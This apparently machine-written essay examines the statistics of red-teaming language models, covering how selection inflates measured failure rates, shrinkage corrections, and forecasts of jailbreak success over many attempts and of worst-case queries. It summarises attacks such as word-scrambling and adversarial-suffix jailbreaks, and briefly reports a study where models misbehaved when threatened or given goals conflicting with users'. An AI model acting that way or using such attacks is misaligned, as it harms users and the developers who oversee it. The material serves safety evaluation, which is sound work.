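The predictions are close at 25 responses, but that is an easier test because the first five responses count toward the total and some of the numbers are tiny. At 150 responses, the prediction is 6% too low for Qwen and 28% too low for Gemma.

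The model's main error is underestimating how many prompts fail rarely. Among prompts with no failures in the first run, it predicts that 691 will fail in the second for Qwen and 127 for Gemma, but 790 and 214 did. Adding a separate group for prompts that never fail, which helped Verine and colleagues with programming tasks, would make these predictions even lower.

Part of Gemma's gap may be chance, because only 84 failing prompts determine the fit. The judge could also have caused some of it. Gemma gave about 841,500 responses to the prompts that had not failed in the first run. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would add about 84 false failures, roughly the size of the gap, and nearly all would be on different prompts. A hand check of 200 responses is far too small to rule out such a low error rate.

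### Why the fit shrinks these results so little

A prompt that failed once in five tries has a measured failure rate of 20%. With Qwen's fitted values, shrinkage lowers this only slightly, to (0.044 + 1)/(0.59 + 5), or 18.7%. Gemma's fitted values lower it to 16.5%, and a Beta(1,9) prior would lower it to 13%.

The difference between populations matters more for the whole group. Qwen's 771 failing prompts had a measured average of 55%, the same as the 22 reported cases in the 1,000-case example. The true average in that example was 32.5%, while the fit gives 50% for Qwen's prompts. A red-teamer who applied Beta(1,9) to Qwen's prompts would report 25%, half the fitted figure.

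Qwen's results shrink so little because the fitted population is split between near-zero and high failure rates. About 78% of its prompts have true rates below 1%, and about 7% have rates above 50%. A prompt that fails once in a thousand tries will fail three times in a batch of five only about once in 100 million batches, so such prompts almost never score high by luck. A prompt that nearly always fails already scores high, so luck can raise its score only slightly.

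Prompts with middling failure rates caused most of the inflation in the 1,000-case example, and Qwen has few of them relative to prompts that fail most of the time. If every prompt either always failed or never failed, one response would show each prompt's true rate, and any correction would make the estimate worse.

The intraclass correlation of a beta-binomial population is 1/(a + b + 1), which is 63% for Qwen's fit and 9% for Beta(1,9). With five responses, the measured rate therefore gets 89% of the weight in the shrinkage estimate for Qwen and 33% under Beta(1,9).

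The estimates for prompts with a single failure are probably still too high, at least for Gemma. Gemma had eight prompts that failed in the first run and never in the next 150 tries, while the fit predicts about one. Qwen had seven such prompts, and the fit predicts six. A prompt with a true failure rate of 16.5% would almost certainly fail at least once in 150 tries. If rare failures are more common than the fit assumes, a single failure in five tries is more likely to have come from a prompt that rarely fails.

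None of this shows that red-team results generally need little correction. The AIRBench prompts came from a fixed benchmark, and nobody had searched for the wordings that worked best. An adaptive search or a higher temperature could produce many prompts with middling failure rates.

### Prompts with the same score

The Beta fit gives every Qwen prompt with no failures in five tries the same estimate, about 0.8%. The Broadwaters tested whether the text of those prompts could tell them apart. They trained a decision-tree model on the five-response results, using numbers that represented each prompt's meaning and simple features like length and punctuation. To keep the test fair, they never trained the model on prompts with the same intent as those it ranked.

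Among the prompts that had shown no failures for Qwen, 41% of the tenth that the model ranked as riskiest failed at least once in the second run, compared with 16% of the whole group. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. A much simpler method, which counted how many of the 20 most similar prompts had failed, did nearly as well.

Prompts with identical scores were therefore not exchangeable, which supports shrinking toward a prediction from each prompt's features. However, the useful features differed between models. The longest prompts produced more failures than randomly selected ones for Gemma but fewer for Qwen, so a red-teamer would need to fit the prediction separately for each model.

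The study ranked prompts and did not estimate their failure rates. A method can be good at finding risky prompts and still misjudge how often they fail. The authors warn against reading the study's scores as calibrated probabilities.

### Rewording what the search found

When a retest uses reworded prompts, the failure rate may fall because the wording changed, not only because selection inflated the original rate. Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts from their searches and collected 90,000 responses per experiment. Across nine experiments, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording caused only a marginal drop. The exception was unnecessary use of mathematics, where the rates were low.

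That marginal drop measures the effect of changing the wording. It gives little information about luck in the search, which had scored each prompt on a single response. A prompt whose one response was a clear failure had a measured rate of 100%, so even a rate in the tens of percent on new responses can be a large fall. The discovery scores alone couldn't have predicted the size of that fall, for the same reason that one response per prompt isn't enough to identify a and b.

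Murray and colleagues modelled their test on one in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2025 study by Chowdhury and others at the non-profit research lab Transluce. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, the team trained models to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. They guided the search with a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour appears. Picking the prompt with the highest estimated bound can still favour lucky estimates, even though using a lower bound is cautious.

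Small rewordings can leave the average failure rate almost unchanged even when larger ones change it a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but it answered "no" only about 65% of the time on average across the 60 wordings that Murray and colleagues list. A couple of those wordings ask whether the sum is *not* 7, so "no" is the right answer to them. The 60 wordings were also written to find out what triggers the error, so they vary more than light paraphrases would. Anyone claiming that a failure survives rewording therefore needs to report how different the rewordings were.

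Other text in the conversation can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. When Murray and colleagues repeated both the search and the retest with the system messages that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures they found were much rarer and harder to reproduce.

In a related experiment, they asked Tülu 3 about real inventions, which it often wrongly denied. Putting earlier exchanges before the question lowered the error rate, even when those exchanges showed the model making the same kind of mistake. The failure rate in a retest inside a finished product could fall for this reason alone, and a red-teamer comparing it with the bare-prompt result might wrongly attribute the drop to luck.

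### New prompts for the same failure

Fresh prompts test whether a failure extends beyond the prompts that revealed it, and can show exceptions that retesting a single prompt would miss. In a narrow version of this test, Murray and colleagues asked "Is 5+8=13?" with other pairs of small numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 said most of the correct sums were wrong. The main exceptions were sums of two equal numbers or of a number and its double. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same error for many sums, though less regularly.

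They also tested whether a formatting habit from Tülu 3's training data could affect its answers to unrelated questions. They restyled 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench to look like the data-extraction tasks in that training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, the control, changed only slightly on both measures, so the restyling probably didn't just make the questions harder. But the experiment can't show how much a discovery estimate was inflated, because there was no earlier failure rate for these questions.

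Rahn and colleagues come closer, because they score whole categories of queries instead of single prompts. Their search found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did for every model and principle they tested. However, they compare the scores of the best category each method found, so those scores may be partly luck. Scoring the winning category again on new queries would give an unbiased score.

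*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates new scenarios for a behaviour the researcher specifies, then measures how often and how severely that behaviour appears. Running it on a behaviour found in an earlier red-team search would work as a confirmation round with fresh prompts, provided the researcher fixed the settings before seeing the results.

Grouping failures into modes doesn't by itself provide this confirmation. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that models answer wrongly, then sorts the errors into recurring patterns. In its main results for 12 models on five benchmarks, the models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions generated during the search. Searching more deeply raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. The rates therefore depend on how well the search finds errors as well as how often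 the model makes them, so they can't be read as failure rates on fresh questions of the same kind.

Järviniemi and colleagues more carefully separated the search for failures from their measurement. After adjusting their 11 test scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, they collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. For each response, they randomly set 12 features of the scenario, such as whether the model was under threat or had a goal that conflicted with its users'. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

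The study's Bayesian model used an uninformative prior, so it did not pull the estimates toward a population of earlier results. The researchers also measured the effects of the features, not how far misbehaviour fell after the scenarios were chosen. The study shows how design can limit selection bias, but it doesn't test whether shrinkage would have corrected the bias afterwards.

### The missing direct test

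No published study appears to have shrunk the failure rates from a red-team discovery round and then checked the shrunken estimates on fresh prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* comes closest. It shrank estimates of accuracy gains and checked them on new questions. It is still unclear whether shrinkage works as well for discovered failures.

The AIRBench data could answer part of it without any new responses. The Qwen fit makes a specific prediction for prompts with each number of failures in the first run:

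| Failures in first 5 | Measured rate | Predicted average in the next 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% |

Comparing the last column with the actual averages would show whether shrinkage improves on the measured rates for the same prompts. For instance, if prompts that failed five times out of five went on to fail 99% of the time, shrinkage would have lowered their rates too much, and these are the prompts a red-team report is most likely to include.

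Testing shrinkage against other corrections would take more reported cases than the 22 in the 1,000-case example. Taking 100 new responses to each of those 22 would give an average with an uncertainty of about 2.4 points around the shrinkage prediction of 32.5%. That would easily distinguish the prediction from the uncorrected 55%, but not from the 36% that the weighted version of conditional likelihood gives. Most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between the cases, so sampling more responses to each would help little. With about 100 reported cases, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.1 points, which is enough to tell 32.5% from 36%.

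A test on fresh prompts would also need several prompts per failure mode in the discovery round. The red-teamer would have to record every prompt and result and finalize the estimates for each mode before writing the new prompts. Rerunning the original prompts at the same time would show how much of any drop in failure rates came from luck and how much from the change of prompts.

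## Whether an average rate is what a safety decision needs

Even if shrinkage passed all those tests, its estimates would be right only on average. A developer deciding what to repair often needs to know something else, such as how many prompts fail more often than some limit, or whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. Using correct averages to answer either question can lead to large errors.

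### Estimates that are too close together

Suppose the developer wants to know how many of the 1,000 cases fail more than half the time. Under Beta(1,9), the share of true rates above 50% is 0.5⁹, or about 2 cases. Nearly 8 cases have measured rates above 50%, because chance spreads the measured rates more widely than the true ones. Almost none have shrunken estimates above 50%. A case needs 10 failures in 10 to get an estimate that high, and only about one campaign in 90 would contain such a case.

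The standard deviation of the true rates is 9.0 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the measured rates and 6.4 for the shrunken estimates. In the normal model, if the true rates have variance τ² and the measurement has weight w, the measured rates have variance τ²/w and the shrunken estimates have variance wτ². Shrinkage narrows the spread too much because it gives every case with 5 failures the same estimate, 30%, although the true rates of those cases differ widely. The same problem arises when statisticians compare hospitals. *Empirical Bayes methods for monitoring health care quality*, a 2020 paper, warns that a histogram of shrunken estimates does not estimate the distribution of the true effects.

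The developer can answer their question using the full posterior distribution. After k failures in 10 trials, a case's true rate follows Beta(1 + k, 19 − k), which gives the chance that the rate exceeds the 50% limit. The sum of these chances over all cases is the expected number of cases above the limit.

| Failures in 10 | Expected cases | Shrunken estimate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% | Expected cases above 50% |
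|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 945.8 | 5% to 20% | 0.2% or less | 0.22 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 25% | 1.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 30% | 3.2% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 35% | 8.4% | 0.45 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 40% | 18% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 45% | 32% | 0.16 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.1 | 50% or 55% | 50% or 68% | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to about 2, as it should. Roughly a quarter of that total comes from cases with 4 failures or fewer, which the red-teamer would not report.

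A typical report might list 22 cases: 14 that failed 5 times, 5 that failed 6 times, 2 that failed 7 times and 1 that failed 8 times. The shrunken estimate of the failure rate is at most 45% for every case, but there is an 81% chance that at least one case has a true failure rate above 50%.

Statisticians have also tried to adjust the list of estimates as a whole. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) uses a method that forces the estimates to have the right spread. In the 1,000-case example, the method multiplies each shrunken estimate's distance from 10% by √2, which raises the estimate for cases with 5 failures from 30% to 38%. The full list looks more realistic, but 38% is too high for those cases.

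Shen and Louis proposed another repair in 1998, called triple-goal estimation because it aims to get the distribution, the ranking and the individual values roughly right together. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) applies it to trial sites in three steps:

1. Draw thousands of values from each site's posterior and pool them.
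2. Take as many evenly spaced quantiles of the pool as there are sites.
3. Give the highest quantile to the site with the highest expected rank, the next to the second, and so on.

For the 1,000 cases, the two highest values would be 57% and 51%, so the list would have the right number of cases above half. But if the top case had failed 8 times in 10, the list would give it a rate of 57%, even though cases like it average 45%. A developer could use such a list to describe the whole collection, but not to quote a rate for one prompt.

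All these methods depend on the assumed population, and *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) names this as a limitation of the triple-goal method. A wrong assumption can distort the number of cases above a limit much more than it distorts an average. In the earlier population of 800 cases that fail 2% of the time and 200 that fail 42% of the time, wrongly assuming Beta(1,9) made the estimated average for the reported cases 8.5 percentage points too low. The same mistake would put about 27 cases above a limit of 40%, when there are actually 200.

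### Success over many attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate per attempt. The share of cases that will fail at least once is the average of this expression over the population. Putting the average rate into the formula overestimates that share, because cases with high rates soon reach 100% and can't rise further to offset the cases near zero.

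With Beta(1,9), the share of cases with no failures after N attempts is simply 9/(9 + N), so 8.3% of the cases would survive 100 attempts. Here is what four calculations would predict from the original 10 tries per case:

| Rate used in the formula | Predicted share failing at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| The population's average rate, 10% | 99.997% |
| Each case's measured rate | 53% |
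| Each case's shrunken estimate | 99.7% |
| Every possible rate, averaged over the population | 91.7% |

The measured rates do worst because they imply zero risk for the 474 cases with no failures in 10 tries. Shrinkage overcorrects by assigning each of those cases a failure rate of exactly 5%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues turn the last row into a forecasting method called SABER. They fit a Beta distribution to the results of a small test by maximum likelihood. When N is large, the share of harmful requests that the attack has broken is approximately

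1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this power law for Beta populations. The exponent a sets how quickly the unbroken share falls. If a is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken, but if a is 0.37, they leave 43%. (One sentence in the SABER paper has this the wrong way round and associates a small a with rapidly growing risk.)

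The version of SABER that worked best starts from the share broken in the small test, S(n), and uses only a from the fit:

predicted S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^a

If a quarter of the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.37, about 11% should still be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They combined three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, and collected 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations. From these, they drew 100 attempts per request at random and predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts.

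SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, which put each request's measured rate into the formula. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results.

Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points. The beta-binomial predictions for the AIRBench prompts were also too low, so a developer should not treat such forecasts as upper limits. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues also give a version that allows for requests that never break, so the predicted share levels off below 100%.

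Ranking attacks by their single-attempt success rates can even put them in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that scrambles words and capital letters had a lower single-attempt rate than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. With one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply averages of about 15% and 27%. By 15 attempts the scrambling attack had overtaken the suffix model, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffix model.

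Corrections for the winner's curse focus on the highest failure rates, but an attacker's success over many attempts depends mostly on the lowest. Over 1,000 attempts, prompts with failure rates of 25% and 75% are both practically certain to fail at least once, while a prompt with a rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 10% chance. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues therefore take most of their samples from the tasks with the fewest successes so far, whereas a red-teamer who chases the highest scores does the reverse. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, which excludes attackers who learn from failed attempts.

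### Forecasting the worst query

A company about to release a model may want to know how bad the worst of several million queries will be, when it can test only a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the highest rates in the test. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in nearly a straight line as ψ increases in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

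Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then a tenfold increase in queries cuts −log p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

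The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

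Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence, which a researcher can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller test closer to ordinary red-teaming, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of when the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. Sampling brings the winner's curse back into the forecast, because the ten highest measured rates are high partly by chance.

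The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and so would users who find new uses for it. OpenAI also points out that older public conversations may not show the same failures or failure rates as current private traffic.

A forecast can fail even when the two distributions match. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They suggest that the tail may bend upward instead of following a straight line, or that the test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In the second case, no correction applied to the prompts in the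 test can account for the risk from the missing kind.

More efficient sampling can help with queries whose risk is low but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method estimates harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but requires access to the model's weights.

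Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries. However, they split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests at random between the test and "deployment" sets, so most of the unseen queries were rewordings of requests already in the test set. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would be harder.

### The costs of the two errors

An inflated failure rate can lead developers to work on the wrong problems, and it makes a later fall in the rate look like a successful fix. An over-corrected rate can lead them to leave a dangerous prompt alone. Jones and colleagues worry more about underestimates because these give developers a false sense of security.

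Uncorrected rates are a poor safety margin for a developer who shares that worry, because the size of the margin depends on the number of samples and the selection rule, which have nothing to do with how harmful the failure is. Schwarzer and Niekum make a similar argument about forecasts that tend to be too high, and recommend adding a deliberate margin to an accurate forecast.

One way to do this is to put the costs into the decision. Suppose the developer considers any prompt that fails more than half the time dangerous. Repairing a case is worthwhile if

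chance that it is dangerous > cost of a repair / cost of leaving a dangerous case

With the chances from the first table, the 1,000-case example gives these rules:

| Cost of leaving a dangerous case, in repairs | Repair cases with at least | Cases repaired | Dangerous cases among them, out of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 failures | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 6 failures | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5 failures | 21.7 | 1.4 |
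| 200 | 4 failures | 54.2 | 1.7 |

The developer can be as cautious as the harm warrants without treating a 30% failure rate as 50%. For severe harms, the rule may call for repairing cases that the red-teamer's threshold excluded. The calculation's accuracy depends on the assumed population, so a cautious developer should repeat it with other plausible populations.

### When one failure is enough

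Some safety researchers would say that this arithmetic is irrelevant for the worst harms. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent even once, the developer has to act, whether the failure rate is 55% or 32.5%. Jones and colleagues write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic".

The winner's curse does little to weaken this position. Selection inflates a prompt's measured failure rate, but it doesn't change whether a particular response is harmful. The main risk is that the judge labeled a harmless response as harmful, which an expert can check by reading it. If the expert confirms that the response is harmful, the prompt's failure rate is above zero, and an attacker with enough attempts will probably succeed.

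If a failure must be reproducible to count, its rate matters, because rare failures are hard to reproduce. A prompt that fails 1% of the time must be retested 299 times for a 95% chance of at least one more failure. If 10 retests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is still 26%. A developer who dismisses a confirmed harmful response after a few retests without failures is making a serious mistake.

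The main objection to "one failure is enough" is that it can leave a developer with too many failures to fix. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. When the model gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests (about 232) produced at least one harmful response. A developer can't prioritise all of them, and many of the failures would be very rare in use. Jones and colleagues likewise point out that optimised searches can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice.

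Shrinking failure rates toward one average doesn't change the order of the prompts if each had the same number of tries. With unequal numbers, the order depends on what the developer wants to know. Under a Beta(1,9) prior, a prompt with 5 failures in 10 tries has an estimated failure rate of 30%, and one with 40 in 100 has an estimated rate of 37%, so the second ranks higher by average rate. But the first has a 3% chance of a true failure rate above 50%, compared with 0.4% for the second, because its rate is less certain after only 10 tries.

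*Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) ranks units by their expected percentile in the population instead of their expected value. The choice of population also matters. *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (2019) gives an example in which fitting a normal prior to a population with a few very large values makes the shrunken ranking wrong, although ranking by the raw measurements would eventually be correct.

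A developer also needs to know how often people will send prompts like the failing one. A prompt that fails 30% of the time but is sent ten times a year causes about 3 failures a year, while one that fails 0.1% of the time but is sent a million times a year causes about 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) observes that automated red-teaming finds where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution of prompts.

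OpenAI tries to measure this directly by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. This lets developers state the rates of misbehaviour they expect in advance and later compare them with what users encounter, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). According to a post of the same title, the simulation in the GPT-5.4 study predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the actual rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

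Eshra and colleagues note that such simulations become less precise as behaviours become rarer. The nerve-agent answer might never appear in a hundred thousand replayed conversations. A developer can rank repairs for common, moderate harms by corrected rates and expected use, but a confirmed catastrophic failure is severe enough to justify starting the repair before anyone has measured its rate precisely.
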